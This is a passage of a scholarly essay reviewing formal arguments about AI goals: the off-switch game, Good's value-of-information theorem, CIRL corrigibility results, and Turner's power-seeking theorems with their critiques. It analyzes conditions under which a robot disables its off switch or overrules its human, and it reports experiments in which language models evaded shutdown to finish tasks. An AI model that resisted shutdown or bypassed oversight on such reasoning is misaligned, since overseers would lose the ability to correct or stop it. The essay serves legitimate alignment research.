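Shah and Grace found in the discussion below Grace's essay that they disagreed less than they had thought. He had denied that intelligence alone implies goals. She had taken it for granted that the AI would have goals of some sort, and had argued that they would grow stronger. Together they arrived at roughly this:

1. People will build extremely capable machines.
2. These machines will have goals at least weakly, meaning that outcomes sometimes affect what they decide.
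3. Anything that has goals weakly has some reason to pursue them more consistently.
4. So these machines will tend to pursue their goals more consistently.

Shah thought the argument made sense from the second step onwards, though neither of them knew how strong the tendency would be. He considered the second step the weak one, and questioned whether GPT-3, then the leading language model, cared about anything.

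Training may supply the missing reason to expect that an AI will care about outcomes. In a later exchange below Shah's essay, a defender of the coherence argument objected that the twitching robot had never been relevant. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI for results, the defender argued, so it penalizes strategies that run in circles and would remove any preference for circular trades. Another reader agreed that this was a good argument but pointed out that it was a different one. It depends on how developers train the AI. Developers now do a lot of this kind of training, rewarding models for answers that a program can verify as correct, so the second step looks stronger than it did in 2021. Experiments are needed to show how far the habits a model learns this way carry over to new situations.

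The remaining argument is that training, competition and sometimes the AI's own efforts will tend to reduce inconsistencies that make it lose something it cares about, especially those it meets often. This gives no reason to expect the AI to satisfy the continuity axiom, since violating continuity involves no sure loss, and only a disputed reason to expect it to satisfy the completeness axiom. We also can't infer from this argument what the AI will want.

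Bales argued that predicting anything from expected utility requires assumptions about what sort of utility function the AI is likely to have, and some about its beliefs. Those assumptions could come from studying the systems that developers train today, or from arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. He gave the example of a function that awards one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An AI with that goal has a reason to survive and acquire resources, much as Bostrom had argued without using the theorem. An AI that cares only about winning its current game can be just as coherent, but has far less reason to do either.

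## The off-switch game and the value of information, from 2016

Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would resist being switched off. But in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues used expected utility theory to show that a machine that is unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch alone (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*).

### A robot, a human and three options

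The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, whose value U only the human knows. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0. Both players receive the same payoff.

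Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Its options are worth

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always makes the better choice, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm, however confident it is. For example, if the action would either gain 10 or lose 10 and the robot is 99% confident of the gain, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. A robot that is certain of the outcome neither gains nor loses by waiting.

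The result also requires the human's choice to depend on U. If the human pressed the off switch at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

Real people are somewhere between perfect judges and lightning. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

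which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e and the limit falls to 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes as it should be. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

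They modelled human error with a formula that makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake, and assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both restrictions and allowed different error rates for good and bad actions. This matters because waiting differs from acting only when the human presses the switch. Let x be the rate at which the human stops good actions and y the rate at which they approve bad ones. In the example, waiting beats acting when

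0.6 × 10 × x < 0.4 × 10 × (1 − y).

The robot has a reason to disable its off switch if the human stops too many good actions, but not if the human approves everything, since it then gets to act anyway. An overcautious supervisor is therefore more likely to lose control of the robot than a careless one, although control is of little use to a supervisor who approves everything.

High stakes can make the robot more likely to wait for the human, if it knows about them. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, a robot 99% sure of the good outcome would expect −0.1 from acting. It would then wait for any human who errs less than about half the time.

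Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes it more willing to wait but less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out, Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. The theorem states that

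Σ P(k) · max EU(a | k) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the possible results k of an observation, and each maximum is over the available acts a. The left side is what an agent can expect if it looks first and then picks the best act for what it has learned. The right side is what it can expect from choosing now.

Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can set a different tax regime in each US state, and picks the best one for each, can't do worse than one that has to pick a single regime for the whole country. Similarly, an agent that looks first can fit its act to each result, and it can ignore the result and do what it would have done without looking.

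The proof has conditions, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, set out:

1. **A fixed option set.** The agent must have the same acts available after looking as before. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
2. **Expected utility maximization, in Savage's form.** An agent that treats its own choices as evidence, like the investor who gave in to blackmail, may refuse free information.
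3. **Conditionalization.** On learning k, the agent must replace its credence in each hypothesis with its earlier credence in that hypothesis given k. It must also be certain beforehand that it will do this and then choose the best act.
4. **No cost.** Looking must use up nothing the agent values and must not change the facts that determine how well its acts turn out.

Ahmed and Salow add the less obvious condition that the possible results must not overlap. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining numbers are even, so "even" looks likely although the true number is odd. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, or for a similar bet on odd, should decline both before looking,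 but after a glance will always buy the losing one. Ahmed and Salow concede that it isn't obvious whether evidence works this way, but that doubt is enough to stop the theorem from being a platitude.

The first condition causes trouble for the off-switch game. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, observes that a robot that waits learns the human's opinion but gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". Suppose the human in the example errs 45% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 from acting. If the robot could hear the answer and still choose for itself, it would expect 2, because even after a "no" there is a 55% chance that the action is good. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does no harm, but the robot acts whatever the human says. If the human never errs, the robot loses nothing by giving up the option to overrule them, so listening and deferring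 are worth the same.

Good's theorem can even give the robot a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. In the example, waiting is worth 5 if the human errs 10% of the time, while disabling the switch and reading a perfectly reliable record of the human's wishes is worth 6.

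### The result in summary

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the incentive to defer comes from both the robot's uncertainty and the human's skill at choosing. Russell brought the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), with an example that Neth recounts. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve 60% of the time, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The calculation is correct if Alice answers according to her true preferences. According to Neth, Russell saw the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

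Shorter versions of the argument often leave out how well the human judges the robot's plan. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond state in the abstract of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that in the single-agent case, uncertainty about human preferences naturally gives the agent an incentive to defer. But if the human is wrong half the time, a robot that is only 60% sure of its plan will still act without asking.

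Other summaries keep more of the conditions. *New paper*, a 2017 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the condition that the robot thinks the human knows more than it does about what to value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and the lack of other sources of information. Critics have left out conditions too. Neth's abstract describes the game as one in which AI agents "always defer to humans", although the original paper has a section on cases where they don't.

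### If the robot has the wrong model

The proof assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the right possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows. An AI is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off.)

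In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. The faulty robot is as unsure about θ as a working one, but it prefers the risky action for both values, so nothing it learns about θ would change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. The human never gains more than 2, so on average they lose by using the robot.

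Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If obedience is hard-coded, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Carey tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then sound robots shut down as well. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the command leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit.

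Carey concluded that people need a shutdown mechanism that relies on as few assumptions as possible, ideally a small module of verified code. A shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so a button that works only when the robot's beliefs about human values are sound has a serious weakness. *Human Control* (2023) later gave four conditions under which a CIRL system shuts down when it should, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the human has observed.

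Defenders have disputed how much Carey's criticism counts against the original work. Smitha Milli and colleagues, including three of the off-switch game's designers, had argued in 2017 that a robot shouldn't always obey a person who makes mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the resulting debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Adam Gleave, in a comment on a post he had helped to write, replied that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that as far as he knew the game's designers had never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The 2016 paper lists wrong models as a subject for future work, which supports Gleave's account. Carey also thought that the CIRL framework could probably describe a system with a verified shutdown module.

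Gleave nevertheless took the problem seriously. An AI that has learned everything it can may have no doubts left, and so no reason to defer to its owner. If it is wrongly convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, it may attribute the owner's request for chocolate to a bias against admitting the truth.

### More rounds, and questions that cost something

Freedman and Gleave's post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changed the game's assumptions one at a time. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a harmful action and is told "switch off" can conclude that this action is bad but a different one might be good. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this by letting them reject an action without ending the game.

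Questions also take up people's time. At 99% confidence, asking even a perfect judge adds only 0.1 to the robot's expected payoff, so a robot that takes the human's time into account will act without asking if the interruption would lower the payoff by more than that. Few people would want a household robot that checked with them before picking up each mug. Gleave preferred a robot that asks only when it is really in doubt, provided that its doubts are well calibrated.

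When Freedman and Gleave's robots failed, most paused or gathered more information instead of carrying out the plan the human had rejected. Freedman and Gleave took some comfort in this, since it suggested that corrigibility might "fail gracefully". One reader replied that human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows exactly how the human goes wrong, and that problems arise when its model of the human or its initial beliefs about human values are wrong. The reader also doubted that breaking complicated plans into small steps makes them safe to approve. For example, a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they were approving. This matters more as AI systems become more capable and can take actions whose consequences their supervisors don't understand.

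### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, give the example of an AI that has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is in a legacy or a modern form. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

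| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best joint policy, the AI bypasses the human half the time, even though the human makes no mistakes and wants the same thing as the AI.

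Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer to the human if the human knows everything the AI knows, and never needs to defer if the AI knows everything the human knows. Between those extremes, telling the human more can make the AI defer less often, and so can letting the two exchange a limited amount of information. Neither change lowers the best payoff they can achieve, so a designer who wants the AI to defer may have to accept a lower payoff.

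How often an AI should ask also depends on what its questions reveal to the human. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that asks about both its good and bad proposals can do worse than one that asks only about the bad ones, because a human who can't tell the good proposals from the bad may shut down both.

### Whether an AI would want to learn

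Neth raised the more basic objection that an AI may not value learning at all. Some decision theories drop the independence axiom so that an agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading, and an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same. Designers might have good reasons to build either kind of agent. For instance, many people dislike risk and want their assistants to respect that.

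Even an ordinary expected utility maximizer may be unsure that it will update correctly. Conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can only approximate it, and a machine that understands this will assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth showed in earlier work that if this probability is above zero, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

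We can't tell from that result how common those situations are. In the example with a 60% chance of success, suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that it will misread a perfect human's answer. Waiting is still worth 5.9, far more than acting. But if the robot were 99% sure of its plan, the same doubt would remove the whole advantage of waiting. Small departures from the ideal are therefore most dangerous when the agent is very confident.

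Neth's other argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice is somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking it is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is a chance ε that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. People lie, deceive themselves and mishear each other at least that often. (The fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, since Alice is as likely to get a hotel worth 90 wrong as one worth 1.)

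The original paper had already shown that a confident robot may overrule an unreliable human. Neth argues that the robot is right to do so only if its initial beliefs are sensible. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now have to specify the right beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. Neth also argues that rare failures matter if an AI can do something irreversible, and cites Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

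A strong guarantee that an AI will defer therefore rests on strong assumptions that may not fit real systems, and weaker assumptions that do fit may not guarantee much.

### Deference without completeness or continuity

The most recent attempt to repair the result, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025), gives up some of the axioms. It recasts the game so that the human first reveals some preferences and the robot learns from them. It proves that the robot stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot accepts supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of this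 part of the work, left open how the result depends on the robot's initial beliefs.

Benavoli and colleagues argue against completeness by pointing to how companies train language models. A company shows people pairs of answers and makes them pick the better one, even if they find the two impossible to compare. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat this as error, and in the original example it would stop waiting for a human who seemed to err half the time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to allow for incomparable options. They also don't assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world, an assumption that is part of Savage's framework and separate from the independence axiom.

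They drop continuity to deal with shutdown itself, citing experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes evaded a shutdown instruction so that they could finish a task. They propose a ranked list of utilities like Hausner's, in which obeying a shutdown instruction comes first and the task second, so no amount of success at the task can make evasion worthwhile. Other proposed designs rely on preferential gaps.

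Strict priority causes the same problem here as it did for the agent that would not risk death at any odds. Any action that makes a future evasion even slightly less likely takes precedence over the whole task, so a robot that can always find another precaution will never start the task. The robot's usefulness therefore depends on how narrowly its designers define evasion.

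## Power-seeking theorems, from 2016

The robot in the off-switch game wants whatever is best for the human. Omohundro and Bostrom worried about machines with other goals, and argued informally that most such machines would try to survive and gather resources. From 2016, several researchers tried to prove this. Their theorems depend on the kind of agent assumed, the goals included and how the world is divided into states.

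### An agent that strips a region of its resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region. The agent follows the plan with the highest utility that its resources allow.

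Suppose people live in one region and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Some plans for that region eventually return the resources they use, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". They proved that if a cheap lunch provides resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

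They illustrated this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 000, and the people in the neighbouring region have 101. Using only its own bits, the agent can burn one and flip another, for a score of 1. It instead burns all three of its neighbours' bits, which gives it enough energy to flip all of its own and score 3.

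An agent that cares somewhat about its neighbours may still harm them. If it values a neighbour's 1 at 0.9, its best plan is to leave the neighbours' 1s alone and burn their 0, even if the neighbours wanted to keep 101 as it was.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several optimists. Some had predicted that powerful AI systems would trade with people, but the agent in the model trades only as long as trade gains it more than force would. Others had predicted that AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. But the agent can take that energy and Earth's too, so these optimists would have to show that collecting Earth's resources would use up more than it gained.

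The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected them to look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. They acknowledged that the agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The result depends most on the premise that the agent cares too little about the people in the region. If it cared enough, the same model would have it leave them alone or help them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects, among other criticisms, that the result is therefore about how an agent trades one value off against another and owes little to instrumental convergence.

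### Power as the best an agent could do

Alex Turner wanted a result that did not assume that goals depend on resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) uses finite Markov decision processes. Such a model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its reward depends only on that state. An optimal policy maximizes expected discounted reward.

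Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They defined the power of a state s, at discount factor γ, as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function, V* is the most discounted reward that an agent with that function can get from s onwards, and E is an average over reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front converts a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice of two permanent homes has a power of about 2/3 for an agent with a long horizon, and a choice of three raises this to about 3/4, because the best of several random numbers tends to be higher than any one of them.

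This measure depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards being switched off, then being switched off is the most powerful state. So Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that one action is better for "most" goals without choosing a probability for each goal. They considered every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. If, for every reward function, at least as many of these arrangements favour going right as favour going left, then optimal policies "tend" to go right.

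### A worked example

An agent can shut down, or it can walk through a doorway into a room and settle permanently in one of two states, A or B. Shutdown, A and B carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent receives the reward again at every step it stays there. The doorway pays nothing. There are six possible orders:

| Shutdown | A | B | The agent enters the room |
|---|---|---|---|
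| 3 | 2 | 1 | never |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | never |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | if γ is above 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | if γ is above 2/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | if γ is above 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | if γ is above 1/3 |

The room contains the best state in four of the six orderings, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward enters the room for two thirds of them. With discounting, the room is worth less because walking through the doorway delays its reward. If shutdown gives a reward of 2 per step from the first step, it is worth 2/(1 − γ). A room that gives 3 per step from the second step is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), which is more only when γ exceeds 2/3. If the walk took ten extra steps instead of one, γ would have to exceed 0.96. When γ is below 1/3, the agent doesn't enter the room for any of the six orderings.

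Turner and colleagues proved their claim about shutdown for the case without discounting. Only the states where the agent ends up matter then, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. If there are at least two other states where it could stay for good, most arrangements of rewards make one of those the best, and the agent must avoid shutdown to reach it. They applied this to Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour escaping, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

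They also have a theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry, which they call hard to satisfy. One branch must contain an exact copy of everything the agent could do in the other. The room contains no copy of shutdown, because an agent that shuts down settles at once, while an agent in the doorway has to keep walking. If the agent could also stop in the doorway for good, the room would contain a copy and the theorem would apply.

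The actual theorems also shuffle the doorway's reward, but the result still depends on the horizon. Suppose the rewards are 100, 98, 90 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to shutdown, the doorway, A and B. Without discounting, entering the room is better in 16 of the 24. At γ = 1/2, the doorway counts as much as everything after it, and shutting down is better in 14 of the 24. Only one of the rewards is bad, so the agent mainly needs to avoid it, and entering the room takes it through more states.

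The result depends as much on how the model describes the world as on the horizon. Suppose the model distinguishes three ways for a computer to be off, for example with its memory wiped, saved to disk or saved to tape, and gives each its own reward. There are now five end states, and the room contains the best one in only two fifths of the arrangements, although the machine itself has not changed. The two-thirds figure assumed that the agent values every way of being off equally but values A and B differently.

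### Turner's first corrections

Turner presented the results on LessWrong in December 2019 and had to correct them within weeks, after Rohin Shah and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy found a mistake in how Turner interpreted the main theorem. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* explains the mistake with an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. A trade school graduate can still go to college, so trade school keeps all three careers open and gives the student more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the best one requires college two thirds of the time, and the student should then go straight to college because trade school would only delay the career.

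So agents don't always head for the state with the most options. Turner admitted that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and softened the original post. A year later, in a review below the post (now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*), Turner conceded that the first version had claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. The review gives another environment in which, under one distribution of rewards, about 91% of goals favour a dead end over a path that keeps a choice open. The final paper includes a case with the same structure as the college example.

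The corrected claim applies when two actions lead to separate sets of end states, and one set contains a copy of the other plus additional states. The action leading to the larger set then has more power and is optimal for most arrangements of rewards, at least without discounting. Turner's post illustrates this with a position in noughts and crosses where five moves would end the game immediately and a sixth would keep five other final positions available. If all ten final positions are equally likely to be the best, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time.

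### How the result was summarized

The abstract of the 2021 paper mentions the symmetries and limits the claim about end states to agents that maximize average reward. The paper's conclusion leaves out the average-reward condition. So does the abstract of the 2022 follow-up, which describes the earlier result as showing that most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues also went beyond the model to imagine a real agent that optimizes its average reward, and wrote that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They extrapolated that optimal policies with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they labelled this a conjecture and added that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

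The paper gave people who worried about AI something to cite other than Omohundro. One researcher reported often sending it to colleagues at Google DeepMind, because specialists in reinforcement learning take a formal conference paper more seriously than *The Basic AI Drives*. A reader of Turner's post similarly wrote that it had been hard to engage the rest of the field without anything rigorous to build on or criticize. The reader thought that even if the formalism turned out to have a fatal flaw, being able to find it would be progress.

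A critic who had spent a long time on the theorems argued that few of the people praising them understood where they applied, since following them takes about 20 definitions that build on one another. The critic listed several kinds of environment where they generally don't:

- **Chance.** The symmetry has to be exact. If one door leads to a good room 90% of the time and another leads to a similar room 89% of the time, no relabelling of states turns one into the other. The paper concedes that irregular randomness can make its conditions hard to meet.
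- **Reversible actions.** If a robot can step into a corridor and back out again, it can reach the same end states whichever way it moves first. When only the long-run average counts, the detour costs nothing, so both moves are optimal for every goal.
- **Cycles.** If one branch contains a loop of three states and the other has no such loop, the second can't contain a copy of the first, however many other options it offers.

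Defenders pointed to cautions in the paper and in Turner's posts that agents rarely see the whole state of the world and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner had also written that most environments people think about seem to have the symmetries the theorems need. The critic accepted that this might be true but found no support for it in the paper. The missing support matters because real environments involve a lot of chance and many actions that an agent can reverse. The theorems apply most safely to irreversible choices with certain results, and permanent shutdown is at least close to irreversible.

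In a review of Turner's post, John Wentworth praised the definition of power but objected to the model, which treats the state of the world as a single object without parts. It therefore can't describe a resource, two agents competing for one, or an agent that controls only part of the world. He compared the real situation to a strategy game, where players can build or destroy almost anything, given time, and a few resource counts largely determine what happens later. Agents that want to influence distant events will compete for whatever nearby things those events depend on. Turner agreed. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does have regions and resources, but it also assumes how the agent's utility depends on them.

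Another reader asked whether the same mathematics could be reassuring, since an agent that keeps its options open avoids irreversible changes. Turner and colleagues suggest, for example, that an optimal agent tends not to break a vase straight away, because it would lose options. Turner answered that an agent keeps its options open only until it uses them. In a branching tree, it goes towards the branch with the most leaves but ends up on one leaf with no options left. The reader still had a point about how much the theorems leave to interpretation, because they don't distinguish between keeping a vase intact and keeping control of a power station.

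### From optimal agents to trained ones

Few real policies are optimal in large environments, and an appendix to the 2021 paper explains why this matters for the definition of power. For every lottery there is a policy that buys the winning ticket, but nobody would say an ordinary player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one branch leads to two outcomes that any agent can easily find, while the other leads to three, two of which require one particular action out of an enormous number. By the paper's definition, the second branch gives the agent more power, but an agent that has only ever found one of its three outcomes does better in the first branch.

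Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They found that many procedures are retargetable, and that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power for most settings. The result covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

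The example with the room shows why optimality matters so little. An agent could pick at random between the two end states that pay at least 2, instead of looking for the best one. Shutdown is one of these two in four of the six orderings, and the agent chooses it half the time in each of those. Across all six, it shuts down a third of the time and enters the room two thirds of the time, the same as an optimal agent without discounting. An agent that wanted the worst state would do the same. The room's advantage comes entirely from having two of the three end states. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always shuts down, whatever the rewards, because that agent is not retargetable.

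Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to what an agent might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge and warned that retargetable training procedures may eventually produce real agents that seek power. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár built on the same model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). According to Thorstad, their result supports the claim that agents will keep options open and avoid shutdown, but not the claim that they will pursue power itself.

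Even without assuming optimality, the argument still depends on counting goals. Turner acknowledged in another essay that most shufflings of a realistic objective are implausible. Developers reward a football program for scoring touchdowns, a simple feature of the game, rather than assigning an unrelated number to each of a trillion positions. If goals depend on a few features, the symmetry has to hold between features, and it may not. In one of Turner's small grids, an agent is rewarded according to its coordinates, which are all negative on the left and all positive on the right. Swapping the coordinates therefore never turns a goal that favours left into one that favours right.

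The count also depends on whether utility is assigned to states or to histories. Suppose an agent either dies or survives, then chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and that a dead agent's actions have no effect. If its utility can depend on everything it does and observes, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories on each side, and dying is better for exactly as many goals as surviving is. If its utility can depend only on what it observes, there is one possible history after death and there may be up to 1,024 after survival. Shah used a utility function that depends on actions to show that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and Turner found that the tendency to seek power disappears completely for utility functions of that kind.

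In May 2023, Turner added a warning to the original LessWrong post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also called its picture of reward cripplingly unrealistic. The theorems treat a reward function as a goal that the agent has, a view Turner had since rejected. He thought the follow-up paper treated reward more realistically and was more likely to apply to real agents.

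Turner also conceded an old argument about optimal policies. A critic had said that thinking about them at all was misguided, because the optimal policy for a human would probably involve being born with enormous knowledge, and we learn nothing from that about how people behave. Turner disagreed at the time, but later described not listening as a serious error that had made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems show something interesting.

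### Which goals survive with few assumptions

In *Instrumental divergence*, which Thorstad summarizes, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would tend to do if we assume very little about its desires. He found only a few instrumental goals that such an agent would tend to pursue, namely preserving its options, keeping its present aims and leaving less of the future to chance. These overlap with Omohundro's drives, but Gallow doubted that they make the agent a threat. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Preferring to keep an option open is also different from preferring to maximize the chance that it stays open. An agent with only the first preference might avoid closing off an option itself but would not necessarily act to protect that option from other threats.

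According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. A defender of the power-seeking argument could reply that a preference for leaving less to chance is troubling enough, since people who might switch an agent off are one source of chance. But how troubling this preference is depends on how strong it is and what else the agent values, so the reply also needs assumptions about the agent's goals.

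### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on the model that Turner and colleagues used. He begins by separating two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

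Thorstad calls his first challenge premise shifting. Turner and colleagues argue that agents will avoid being shut down, which helps to answer the objection that we could switch off a machine that aims to take over. But their argument doesn't show that machines will aim to take over. Their definition of power doesn't show this either, because an agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent whose goal is to save whales seeks power in this sense when it puts itself in a good position to save them.

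Thorstad's account of what the theorems leave out is fair. Turner and colleagues had written that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad's criticism is more damaging to people who cite the paper as proof of the stronger claim. Avoiding shutdown could lead to conflict if people try hard enough to switch an agent off, but, as Thorstad argues, how far the agent would go depends on what it values.

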